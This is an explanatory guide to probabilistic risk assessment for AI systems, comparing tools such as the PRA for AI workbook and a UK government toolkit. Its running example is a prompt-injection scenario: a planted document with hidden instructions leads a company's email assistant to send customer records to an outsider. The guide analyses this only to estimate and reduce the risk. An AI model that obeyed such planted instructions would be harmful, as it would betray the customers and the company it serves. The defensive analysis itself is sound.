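# Templates and Guided Workflows for Probabilistic Risk Assessment of AI Systems

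## What probabilistic risk assessment is and why AI assessors need tools for it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a system is to cause harm, and how much harm, by listing the ways harm can happen and giving each a likelihood and a severity. Engineers developed the method in the aerospace and nuclear industries, and its first large application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Researchers are now adapting it to artificial intelligence, and the fullest adaptation so far is a spreadsheet called the PRA for AI workbook. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the workbook and the reasoning behind it.

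Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its customers' records and to email. An outsider sends in a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and emails the records to the outsider. An assessor, the person who fills in the forms and makes the estimates, has to work out how much this risk should worry the company.

### Three questions

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that to analyse a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

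R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the company with the assistant, one line would describe the planted-document scenario, its probability within a year, and the number of customers whose records would leak.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. The company's hazard is that its assistant reads text from strangers and can send email. A rule that blocks email to outside addresses lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

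Risk in this sense also depends on what the person estimating it knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a Los Angeles case in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Not knowing this, the man would reasonably have called it perfectly safe to reach in. A risk estimate therefore means little without a record of the knowledge behind it, which is one reason AI assessment forms have so many fields for evidence and assumptions.

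### Event trees and fault trees

Few people can put a sensible probability on a whole scenario at once, so analysts break it into steps. For example, a pan of oil in a kitchen might catch fire about once in twenty years (an invented number).

An event tree runs forward from a first event, here the burning pan. Suppose the smoke alarm has a 90% chance of sounding. If it sounds, suppose there is a 95% chance that someone puts the fire out before it spreads, and if it doesn't, a 50% chance. The tree then has four endings, since the alarm either sounds or doesn't, and in each case the fire is either put out in time or spreads.

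| After the pan catches fire | Calculation | Chance per pan fire |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds, someone puts the fire out | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Alarm sounds, nobody puts it out | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Alarm silent, someone puts the fire out | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Alarm silent, nobody puts it out | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.050 |

The kitchen burns in every sequence where nobody puts the fire out, and the probabilities of those sequences add up to 0.095. Multiplying by 0.05 pan fires a year gives 0.00475 burnt kitchens a year, or one in about 210 years. Nuclear analysts do the same calculation for pipes and pumps, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public guide, *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They add up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to one outcome, then multiply the total by the frequency of the event that starts them.

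In a fault tree, the analyst starts with a harm, such as the burnt kitchen, and works backward to its causes. The kitchen burns if a pan catches fire AND nobody puts it out in time. A silent alarm makes the second more likely, and the alarm stays silent if its battery is flat OR its sensor is dead. If the battery is flat 8% of the time and the sensor is dead 2% of the time, the chance of a silent alarm is 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or about 0.1. The event tree uses this figure for a silent alarm, and analysts commonly join the two diagrams this way.

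Now the household buys a second alarm. If the alarms fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the owner always changes both batteries on the same day, and forgets both in the same year, they go flat together and the chance that neither alarm sounds is still about 8%. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) counts the failure to deal systematically with such dependencies among the chief faults of purely verbal risk judgements. The company would have the same problem if it ran two outgoing-mail filters on the same language model.

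The last item on the list is severity. Suppose a pan fire that someone puts out costs $200 in cleaning and a burnt kitchen costs $40,000. The household then has a 5% chance each year of losing at least $200 and about a 0.5% chance of losing $40,000, so its average loss is about $200 a year. A family that breaks $200 worth of crockery every year has the same average loss but does not run the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" and wrote "probability and consequence" instead. They wanted analysts to report the whole curve of losses against their chances, along with a family of curves to show how unsure they are of the frequencies.

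### What the method needs and what AI systems supply

An assessor could in principle check every number in the kitchen example, since alarm makers test sensors and fire services count pan fires. According to Paté-Cornell, a conventional assessment draws on statistics from the system itself, data from similar systems elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants had no earlier plants to take data from, so they used experience with the reactors in early US Navy submarines.

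Even with good sources, estimates of an accident's consequences are less certain than estimates of how often the equipment fails. The NRC regards estimates of how often a reactor core is damaged as fairly firm, because engineers understand the protective systems well. It regards estimates of health effects and economic losses as the least certain, because they depend on factors such as the wind. AI assessors usually want to estimate consequences of this kind, but they have no equivalent of the core-damage estimate to build on.

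An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model cannot be divided this way, because its behaviour emerges from training and no designer specified it piece by piece. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, goes further and calls fault trees unsuitable for AI. Hardware techniques assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but software and AI failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the conditions do. For example, if a certain wording in a planted document causes the company's assistant to fail once, it may well do so every time.

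This objection is sound against treating a model like a pump with a failure rate. It is weaker against drawing a tree whose branches are events in the world, such as a document arriving, the assistant obeying it, and an email getting past the filter. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents fault and event trees of this kind for election disinformation and phishing. The tree cannot supply the probabilities of its branches, so the assessor has to estimate them from tests and judgement.

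Failure records would help, but there are few good ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports worries about selective reporting in AI incident databases. It adds that an entry often shows that something happened but not which AI capabilities played a part.

Short records also weaken a standard defence of PRA. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that this is also true of analyses of the alternatives to a reactor. They proposed adding an "other" category and estimating its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. That evidence is stronger when the record is longer. By a common rule of thumb, a thousand reactor-years without an event are strong evidence against a rate above about three per thousand reactor-years.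 Six months without an event at one company are strong evidence only against rates above about six a year, and by then the company may have switched to a new model.

A conventional assessment also needs a system with defined operating limits. Khlaaf compares aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so Khlaaf considers its risk intractable to evaluate until someone states the use. The company's assistant is easier to assess than the model inside it because the company can write down the assistant's tasks, users and permissions.

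Some people also try to make the system fail. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector whose attackers learn from their first hundred failures before trying again, so the attempts are neither independent nor alike. Such learning can greatly increase the probability that an attack succeeds. If each planted document had a one in a thousand chance of working, the probability that at least one of a hundred would work would be just under 10%. If the outsider learned enough from each try to raise the chance by another one in a thousand, that probability would be above 99%.

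### Frameworks, templates, workflows and rubrics

The best-known guidance documents on AI risk are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Each is a framework that outlines who should be responsible, what to look into and when to review. Such frameworks deliberately leave much open. NIST notes that opaque systems complicate the measurement of risk, and states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left the evaluation of how well the framework works to future work, and a revised version of the framework is in progress.

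Khlaaf draws the useful distinction here. Risk management is a continuing activity of a whole organisation, while a risk assessment is a method for finding and evaluating the risks of one system, and people often confuse the two. A company could follow a management framework faithfully and still not know how to put a likelihood on the planted document. Wisakanto and colleagues find the existing frameworks and standards short of detail on how to search for hazards, how to estimate risk and how to record uncertainty. They have a tool to offer for exactly this gap, so one might discount the complaint a little. But Jackson and colleagues see the same hole in the law: recent rules ask AI developers for risk assessments and largely leave the method undefined. (Wisakanto is one of the authors of that paper too.)

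The tools that fill the gap have three main components, and most products combine them.

A template is a form with fixed fields. For the planted document, the fields would cover the steps from the document's arrival to the leak, the evidence for each step, the assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if one of those assumptions were wrong. The template is meant to stop assessors leaving things out, especially assumptions they no longer notice they are making. Wisakanto and colleagues stress this because an assessment can become invalid when an assumption about the system's behaviour fails, and nobody can check an unrecorded assumption.

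A guided workflow is a set order of steps, with instructions for each. Without one, teams tend to assess the dangers they have already heard about. With one, they go through a catalogue of possible hazards and then write scenarios before they score anything. Newcomers also don't have to invent a method.

A scoring rubric is a table that defines what each score means, usually with reference examples. Without one, two assessors may agree that the leak is "unlikely" when one means one chance in ten and the other means one in ten thousand. In the workbook, likelihood scores stand for ranges of odds that mostly differ by factors of ten.

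These are the designers' intentions. When Wisakanto and colleagues published, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests.

### The charge of false precision

Many people's first reaction is that the numbers are made up. No one has counted how often assistants of this kind leak records under attack, let alone how often AI systems cause catastrophes, so the estimates are guesses, however precise they look. Worse, a guess given as a number may persuade people who would have questioned it in words. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn of this "quantitative bias". Khlaaf doubts that the novel failures of AI systems can be quantified at all in the way engineers have quantified failures of control equipment.

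Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of counting repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To fix the scale, they imagined a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a number no higher than 632. On this view, one can use probability even when data are scarce, because it expresses how much one does not know. This answers the claim that probabilities assigned with little data are meaningless, though they may still be inaccurate.

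Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible, and they say they are not pursuing "spurious precision". Their assessors choose a broad probability band and write down why. Suppose the company's assessor expects one planted document a year, thinks the assistant will obey one in twenty, and thinks the mail filter will miss one leak in ten. The chance of a leak getting through is then one in 200 a year, which falls in the band from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. A colleague objects that such documents arrive every month, which would raise the chance to about 6% a year, one band higher. They now know that they disagree about how often the documents arrive, which they can check in the mail logs. If they had used only the labels "low" and "moderate", they might have argued for much longer without finding that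 out.

This is a good reply for the assistant, where most of the steps can be tested. It is weaker when there is less evidence. If an honest assessor could defend any of four neighbouring bands, picking one is still false precision, on a coarser scale. In such cases, the written reasoning keeps more of its value than the score does. Jackson and colleagues observe that building a risk model helps even before anyone puts numbers in it, because doing so reveals hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps on which the whole scenario depends.

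## Choosing a tool, its depth and its scope

The company with the email assistant can choose among at least five published tools, but only two are forms it could download and fill in today. One is the PRA for AI workbook. The other is a spreadsheet in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which came out on 8 September and is meant for teams that build, buy or run AI products.

The remaining three demand more from the user. Jackson and colleagues' review of the field describes a six-step method from SaferAI, a research organisation. Analysts pick representative scenarios, set a baseline from historical data, and have experts estimate how much AI adds to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked uncertain quantities) to judge whether a cyber threat has crossed a limit that calls for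 action. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti et al., 2026) presents a prototype, led from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, that turns news reports of AI incidents into a searchable model.

| Tool | What the team supplies | What the team gets | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI workbook | Scenarios for each part of a catalogue, with evidence, assumptions, and levels for likelihood and severity | A report card of the highest risk levels, a count of scenarios by level, and a log of the reasoning | Days to months, depending on the depth setting |
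| SaferAI's six-step method | A few detailed scenarios, historical data, test scores and expert estimates | A range for expected yearly damage | High, mostly for the experts' time |
| Bayesian networks for thresholds | A large set of linked variables and their probabilities | The probability that a threat crosses a set limit | A research project |
| UK toolkit | Answers to a list of questions, and ratings from 1 to 5 | A risk register with scores from 1 to 25 | Low |
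| Bozen-Bolzano prototype | News reports, a vocabulary of terms, and checks by hand | Figures for how often reports link a system to a hazard or risk class | Moderate, mostly programming and checking |

The entries in the effort column are judgements, because the designers publish few figures. Jackson and colleagues say that collecting expert estimates is slow and usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also warn that the tables behind a Bayesian network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A yes-or-no quantity with three yes-or-no inputs needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one with ten inputs needs 1,024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* leaves open whether to build one large network or several smaller ones, so its approach is for now a plan for researchers.

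SaferAI's method and the networks suit a developer or regulator studying one serious threat in detail, for example by estimating how much a new model would add to cybercrime. They require too much work for a company deciding whether to switch on an email assistant next month.

### The UK toolkit

The toolkit follows the Orange Book, the British government's general guide to risk management. The toolkit includes written guidance, a long list of questions, a spreadsheet for recording risks and a dashboard. The guidance recommends a team under an "AI governance officer", with engineers, data and security staff, lawyers, people who know the business, and end users. In a small organisation, one person can fill several of these roles.

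The team looks for risks under nine headings: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. Under security, for example, the team has to say who the new attackers are, what type of data the model takes in, and whether unexpected data could cause new problems. A team that answered these questions carefully for the email assistant would probably think of the planted document.

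Next, the team rates each risk for likelihood and impact. The guidance defines impact in several ways, including downtime, complaints and damage to reputation, but money is the simplest.

| Rating | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Below £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
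| 5 | Above 80% | Above £1 million |

The team can base the likelihood rating on past records, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials with users. The spreadsheet then multiplies it by the severity rating. Suppose a leak would cost the company £2 million, which has a severity rating of 5. The first assessor put the chance of a leak at 0.5% a year, a likelihood rating of 1, so the score is 1 × 5 = 5. The colleague who expected planted documents every month put the chance at about 6% a year, a likelihood rating of 2, so the score is 2 × 5 = 10.

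Judging by the guidance, the spreadsheet does not calculate a probability. People choose a band, and the band's probability range is not used in the multiplication. According to the guidance, the dashboard shows "the chances of different degrees of success and failure", but the scoring instructions do not explain how to calculate these. A team should quote them as probabilities only if it can find the formula in the file.

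Multiplying ratings can also give very different risks the same score. A 4% chance of losing £2 million and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 both score 5, although the average losses are £80,000 and £4,500. Multiplying ratings is a cruder version of the "probability times consequence" formula that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. The bottom band is also a problem for rare disasters, because one chance in 25 and one in a million both get a likelihood rating of 1.

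After scoring, the team compares each risk with the organisation's "risk appetite", which has five settings from "averse" to "eager". The guidance describes this as the most challenging part of any such toolkit and calls for measurable levels, but its own examples aren't measurable. The sample statements for security cover prompt injection (the usual term for hidden instructions like those in the planted document) and range from "no tolerance" through "minimal" and "limited" to "willing to accept". The company couldn't tell from these whether a 10 is too high, so it would have to set that limit itself.

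If the score is too high, the team can avoid the risk by removing the assistant's access to email, limit it with a filter, transfer part of it to a supplier by contract, or accept it.

### The Bozen-Bolzano prototype

Fumagalli and colleagues presented their prototype tool at CAiSE 2026, an information systems engineering conference. They start from the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four risk classes (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), mainly by purpose and setting. Critics object that these classes ignore how probable and how serious the harm is in a given case. The tool therefore adds three terms from climate research: hazard, an event that may cause loss; vulnerability, whatever makes someone susceptible to the hazard; and exposure, being where the hazard can reach them.

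One of their examples is a model that a personnel department uses to screen job applicants. The hazard is the rejection of a candidate. It results from poor training of the model, which in turn results from labelling errors in the training data. The candidate's ethnicity is the vulnerability.

The process has six tasks. The user imports the news reports, then cleans them and removes duplicates so that a widely covered incident is not counted many times. A language model extracts the systems, hazards and other terms, with a brief reason for each choice. The user validates this output and can send it back. A script then uses the approved terms to build a model in ProbLog, a programming language in which statements can carry probabilities. Finally, the user queries this model and returns to the extraction step if the answers are unsatisfactory.

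Fumagalli and colleagues took the reports for their trial from the OECD's portal of AI incidents. They compared three small language models on 100 reports they had labelled by hand, and chose gemma3 for its precision and the quality of its explanations.

The probabilities in the result are shares of news reports. For facial recognition, the prototype returned 0.333 for "unacceptable", 0.167 for "high", 0.167 for "limited" and 0.333 for "minimal", so a third of the classifications of facial recognition systems in the data were "unacceptable". One sample rule flags any system for which the "unacceptable" share reaches 0.3. But these four fractions could come from as few as six classifications. If they did, one more report in another class would lower the share to two in seven, or about 0.29, and remove the flag.

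The company also cannot treat such a share as its own chance of harm. If ten out of 40 news reports about office assistants involve leaked records, the 25% doesn't measure how often an assistant leaks, because the thousands of assistants that worked normally never made the news. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a small or biased set of reports would weaken the results, and they present the software as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. For now, the software is most useful for suggesting scenarios that an assessor might not have thought of.

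### The workbook's scale and current version

For most organisations the choice is between the two spreadsheets, and it usually depends on the size of the possible harm. A leak that costs £2 million gets the highest impact rating in the UK toolkit. The same leak falls below the lowest harm severity level in the PRA for AI workbook, which starts at $10 million in damage or one death. For very large harms, the workbook can distinguish a one in a thousand chance from one in ten million, which the UK toolkit cannot do.

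A company concerned mainly about its own budget will therefore get more from the UK toolkit. A developer whose model might contribute to a blackout or an epidemic needs the workbook. Either tool could suit the email assistant, depending on how many customers' records it can open. The company can also combine the two, since the UK guidance lets teams keep their own risk register if it tracks enough information, and the workbook's entry log would qualify.

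The workbook is unfinished. According to the PRA for AI project's release page, version 0.9.0-alpha came out on 21 October 2024 with basic functions, and version 0.9.1-alpha followed on 19 November with an updated workflow and report card. The project expected to release 0.9.2-alpha, with a more detailed catalogue of hazards, in June 2025. The latest known version is still 0.9.1-alpha, now two years old, so a team should check the project's site for a newer one before starting.

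It should also look through the workbook before making plans based on the research paper. Wisakanto and colleagues describe tables of capability levels and knowledge levels as part of the workbook, but the release page lists those tables as upcoming features.

### Assessment maturity levels

The workbook has eleven settings, called assessment maturity levels (AMLs), that determine how broad and deep an assessment will be. The name is a little misleading, because the levels don't measure how experienced the organisation is.

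The settings refer to the workbook's catalogue of aspects, which are the features of an AI system and its surroundings that assessors use to search for hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues list about 60 aspects in ten groups, such as reasoning, agency, operational affordances (the system's means of acting) and harm to individuals. Each setting has a three-digit code.

| Digit | Value | What the assessors do |
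|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Score each aspect group as a whole |
| First | 1 | Score each group after considering the aspects inside it |
| First | 2 | Score every aspect separately |
| Second | 1 | Take the groups or aspects one at a time |
| Second | 2 | Also look for risks that arise when two of them combine |
| Third | 0 | Leave out the wider spread of harm |
| Third | 1 | Also trace how harm could spread through society |

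AML-008, the exception to the pattern, is the lightest setting. Assessors score whole groups, and only within a focused range. The company might look only at operational affordances and harm to individuals, for example. This is useful as a first look, or for a system with few powers, such as an assistant that summarises documents but cannot open customer records or send anything. It is a poor basis for approving a system with wide access, because the team chooses the range before it knows where the dangers are.

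With AML-120, assessors score all ten groups, consider the aspects within each, and check the groups for combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend it for standard assessments. It seems the right default for the email assistant, because the leak can happen only if the assistant combines three things: it reads text from strangers, can open the records and can send email.

Even so, this combines three features, and the workbook's matrix covers only pairs. Wisakanto and colleagues give a similar example, in which advanced reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access together make sophisticated attack planning possible. They advise teams to look for such cases in lists of known and imagined threats, since checking every combination of three would take too long.

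The AML-221 setting turns on nearly every feature. Assessors score each aspect separately, check the pairs, and then apply a list of "propagation operators", which are ways that harm grows or spreads. One is accumulation, where small harms add up to a large one. Another is correlation, where many copies of a system fail together. If a thousand companies used the same assistant, one well-written malicious document might work against all of them. This setting makes sense for the firm that sells the assistant to those companies, or for the developer of the underlying model, but a single customer could not act on much of the analysis.

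### What an assessment costs

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an assessment takes substantial resources, and that the deeper settings can be prohibitive for small organisations or urgent decisions. They don't say how many hours one takes, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose four assessors select 20 aspects, write three scenarios for each, and each spend 45 minutes per scenario. The assessment would take 20 × 3 × 0.75 × 4 = 180 person-hours, or a little more than a full working week for each assessor.

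| Plan | Scenarios | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten aspect groups | 30 | 90 |
| 20 selected aspects | 60 | 180 |
| All 60 or so aspects | 180 | 540 |

Checking combinations takes extra time. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and at five minutes a pair the four assessors would need another 15 person-hours in total, which brings AML-120 to about 105. Sixty aspects form 1,770 pairs, which would take 590 person-hours. AML-221 would then take over 1,100 person-hours, not including the time needed to consider how harm spreads.

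Halving the depth, from 20 aspects to ten groups, saves 90 hours but leaves fewer scenarios for each aspect. Three of the aspects, tool accessibility, access control and system cybersecurity, would get nine scenarios between them in the longer plan but share three with the rest of their group in the shorter one. If the team uses those three on a stolen password, a botched release and an overloaded server, no scenario covers the planted document. The report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios the team wrote, so a reader would see a normal score for the group and would not see that a scenario is missing.

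Using two assessors instead of four would also save 90 hours and keep all 60 scenarios, but it would lose two points of view. It is probably better to keep all four and divide their time unevenly. Ten minutes per assessor on each of the 60 scenarios takes 40 person-hours, and a full 45 minutes on each of the 15 most worrying takes another 45, for a total of 85. In a quick first look, assessors will sometimes dismiss a scenario that deserved more attention, but it stays on the list, where a colleague can challenge the decision.

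### What to decide before starting

Two careful assessors who agree on every fact about the assistant can still report very different risks if they assess different things. The workbook has fields for most of the choices that lead to these differences, and a team using any other tool should record those choices too.

The most basic choice is the boundary of the system. A language model on its own has no access to customer records or email, so its chance of leaking the records is zero. Connected to both, it becomes the assistant from the earlier estimate, with a one in 200 chance of leaking them each year. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, which is the only sensible choice for this company. The workbook also has a field for whether the assessment covers one build of a model, a family of versions or a whole product line, which affects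 how long the assessment stays valid. If the supplier replaces the model in March, an assessment of one build no longer describes the assistant the company is running.

The time frame matters almost as much. Wisakanto and colleagues give one year and five years as examples. If nothing changes from year to year, one chance in 200 a year becomes about one in 40 over five years and moves up one likelihood band in the workbook. The UK toolkit's likelihood table has no time period, so the team has to add one. The colleague's estimate of 6% a year rises to about 27% over five years, and the score goes from 10 to 15 even though the danger is the same.

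Next, the team has to decide whether to count the safeguards. Without the mail filter, the chance of a leak would be one in 20 a year instead of one in 200. Wisakanto and colleagues say that their framework assesses how "inherently" risky a system is, which suggests leaving safeguards out, but the workbook's field for system assumptions includes "implemented or assumed guardrails". Estimating both ways is safest, since the difference also shows how much the company depends on the filter. Together with the time frame, this choice can change the estimate far more than any disagreement about the facts. The chance of a leak is 0.5% over one year with the filter and about 23% over five years without it.

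Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend a team over a single assessor. In their procedure, team members make separate estimates, discuss large differences, and then record the highest remaining estimate to guard against underestimating the risk. This rule pushes scores up as teams grow. If each assessor has a 20% chance of settling on a higher band than the evidence supports, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four independent assessors will do so. Discussion should remove some of these errors, but team and individual scores are still not directly comparable. The workbook's type code records the kind of assessor, along with the depth and version. For example, AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T stands for a team assessment.

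The team may not control the last choice, its access to the system. An outside assessor might be allowed to test only 20 planted documents. If the assistant obeys none of them, the assessor can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. With one document a year and the same filter, the chance of a leak could still be as high as one in 70. An assessor inside the company who tested 1,000 documents without a failure could lower that limit to about one in 3,300, two bands lower in the workbook, provided that the test documents were as deceptive as a real attacker's.

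## Finding hazards and writing them up as scenarios

Once the company has chosen the PRA for AI workbook and set the scope of the assessment, its assessors have to work out what could go wrong with the email assistant. Following the workbook, they go through its catalogue of aspects one at a time, ask how each could lead to harm, and write up the answers as scenarios.

### The catalogue of aspects

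The catalogue's full name is the Aspect-Oriented Taxonomy of AI Hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues derived its structure by asking what any AI system needs to perceive its surroundings, process what it perceives and act on the result. This gave them four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software. Domain knowledge is its potentially dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biology or critical infrastructure. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as a connection to a mail server. Impact domains are who or what is harmed: individuals, society and the biosphere.

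Below the categories, the catalogue narrows in steps to single hazards. The examples for the last two levels here are invented.

| Level | Name | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| TL0 | Aspect category | Affordances |
| TL1 | Aspect group | Operational affordance |
| TL2 | Aspect | Tool accessibility |
| TL3 | Hazard cluster | Misuse of connected tools |
| TL4 | AI hazard | A stranger's text causes the assistant to send an email |

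Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage only at the top three levels. The hazards at the bottom are examples, and assessors have to add their own from incident databases, specialist catalogues and brainstorming. One catalogue they recommend is MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of techniques that attackers use against computer systems. An assessor who reads its entry on phishing, for instance, might realize that an AI system could write a different phishing message for every victim.

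The categories overlap on purpose. An assessor could think of the planted document under autonomous data management (a capability), tool accessibility (an affordance) or individual privacy and security (an impact domain). This produces some duplicates but gives the team three chances to find the scenario.

Of the 61 aspects in the published catalogue, 32 are capabilities and only six are affordances. Giving every aspect equal time may be right for the developer of a new model. The company's assistant, however, is dangerous mainly because of its access to records and email, so its assessors should spend more time on the six affordances than an even split would allow.

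### Ways to question an aspect

The main search technique is bottleneck analysis. The assessors imagine raising one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and look for the point at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. For example, the aspect might be tool accessibility. If the assistant can only draft emails, an employee still has to send them. If it can email colleagues, a bad message stays inside the company. If it can email any address, a planted document can cause a leak that no employee sees. The assessors can write up that leak as a scenario and consider withdrawing the permission to email outside the company.

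They also check each aspect for two kinds of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues attribute harm to competence when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and to incompetence when it fails at something they do want. The assistant would cause harm through incompetence if it confused two customers with the same surname and sent one the other's records, and through competence if it helped a dishonest employee write a convincing fake invoice. An accuracy test could reveal the first problem but would miss the second, because the assistant did exactly what the employee asked.

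Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and the workbook gives examples of harm from both competence and incompetence at every severity level. In the reasoning group, one example of harm from competence at the lowest level is a new scam that steals about $20 million. They also warn that assessors often overlook harms that combine the two. The planted document is one of these, because the assistant is bad at telling a stranger's text from its employer's instructions but good at carrying out instructions. A more capable model might therefore leak more records even if it were no easier to fool.

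Assessors check pairs of aspects using a grid called the aspect interaction matrix. For each pair, they ask whether the combination opens a new route to harm, makes an existing one worse or changes its nature. For example, a model that writes persuasively can produce a generic scam letter. If it can also open customer records, it can write each customer a scam letter about their last order. Assessors write up every such finding as a new scenario.

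The last technique traces how harm spreads, using the workbook's table of 26 propagation operators. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that is biased against one group of patients. The small harms add up over time (accrual). Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group is harmed there too (correlation). Medical practice then adapts to the systems and comes to rely on them (entrainment), and the result is a public health problem. Testing single diagnoses would show little of this. The later steps are also hard to measure, so assessors usually have to rely on structured expert judgement.

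### The planted document as a risk pathway

So far the team has only the idea that someone might trick the assistant into leaking records. Before estimating how likely that is, they write it out as a causal chain. Wisakanto and colleagues call this chain a risk pathway and divide it into six elements.

| Element | In the planted-document scenario |
|---|---|
| Source aspect: the feature of the system where the chain starts | Autonomous data management: the assistant takes in outside documents without a person approving each one |
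| Hazard next to the source | An outsider can plant a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate steps | The assistant retrieves the document during routine work and follows the instructions; the outgoing checks miss the message |
| Propagation operator: how the risk passes along the chain | Adversarial exploitation: someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause harm |
| Hazard next to the harm | Customer records leave the company |
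| Terminal aspect: the domain where the harm occurs | Individuals' privacy and security |

Wisakanto and colleagues work through a very similar case, in which a malicious document enters an AI agent's knowledge base and later causes the agent to forward sensitive data. Their version has no outgoing checks. Including the checks as a separate step lets the company estimate the risk both with and without them.

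A conventional assessment usually begins with an initiating event, such as a machine failure. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* lists equivalents for AI, including a hostile user getting around a model's safeguards, further training that changes its behaviour, and a sudden jump in capabilities. In the company's scenario, the initiating event is the document's arrival.

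The assessors also have to decide how specific to be. They could write ten scenarios instead of one, with a fake invoice in the first, a fake job application in the second, and so on. If the total chance of a leak is one in 200 a year and the ten types are equally likely, each has a chance of about one in 2,000, which is one likelihood band lower in the workbook. Since the report card does not add scenarios together, the same danger could look smaller just because the team described it in more detail. It is better to keep one scenario for all documents that work the same way, and to write a separate one only when the steps or the safeguards differ.

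Assessors can build a pathway from either end. In forward chaining, they start with the source and ask at each step what could happen next, as in an event tree. If they start with the assistant reading documents from strangers, they reach the leak but also other outcomes. For example, the hidden instructions might cause the assistant to change a supplier's bank details or give an employee a false answer.

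Backward chaining starts with the harm and works back to what must have happened before it, as in a fault tree. Customer records can reach an outsider only if someone or something with access to them uses a channel that leads out of the company. That channel could be email, a shared link, or a client message into which an employee pastes the assistant's answer. A filter on the assistant's email covers only the first, so backward chaining has identified two routes missing from the original scenario.

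Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions and checking the forward analysis against the backward one. For harms to society as a whole, the middle of the chain may stay unclear in either direction. PRA for AI says that full pathways are often "uncertain or unknowable" and tells assessors to focus first on the two ends of the chain.

### When to stop looking

The published method sets no fixed number of scenarios. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, how many are enough depends on the aspect, the purpose of the assessment and the information available. Before moving to the next aspect, assessors have to write down why they think they have looked far enough. They might write that they ran out of time or that their last five ideas were versions of earlier ones, and readers can then judge how much to trust each reason.

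Since time is short, the assessors begin with the pathways that seem most severe, guided by the literature and prominent threat models. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the bias toward well-known dangers that the catalogue is meant to correct. A team could reduce this bias by reserving one scenario per aspect for a danger that none of its members has read about.

The workbook is designed for breadth because of the same shortage of time. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an assessment can rarely be both broad and deep, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes sense because missing a hazard can distort the estimate more than misjudging one. If the assessors misjudge the likelihood of the planted document by a factor of three, their estimate moves by one band at most. But if they spend the whole week on it and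 miss a faulty setting that has a 20% chance of exposing the same records, the likelihood they report will be two bands too low. Depth is better when someone has already chosen the question, for example when a regulator wants to know how much a model adds to one kind of cyberattack.

The list will be incomplete however broad the search is. The experts at the workshop Jackson and colleagues organised warned that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. Suppose the company finds three ways for records to leak, with chances of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% a year, and puts the total at about 1%. If it missed two more ways, each with a chance of 0.4% a year, the true figure is about 1.8%. Likewise, a longer list in the workbook, scored in the same way, could only raise the highest risk level or leave it unchanged.

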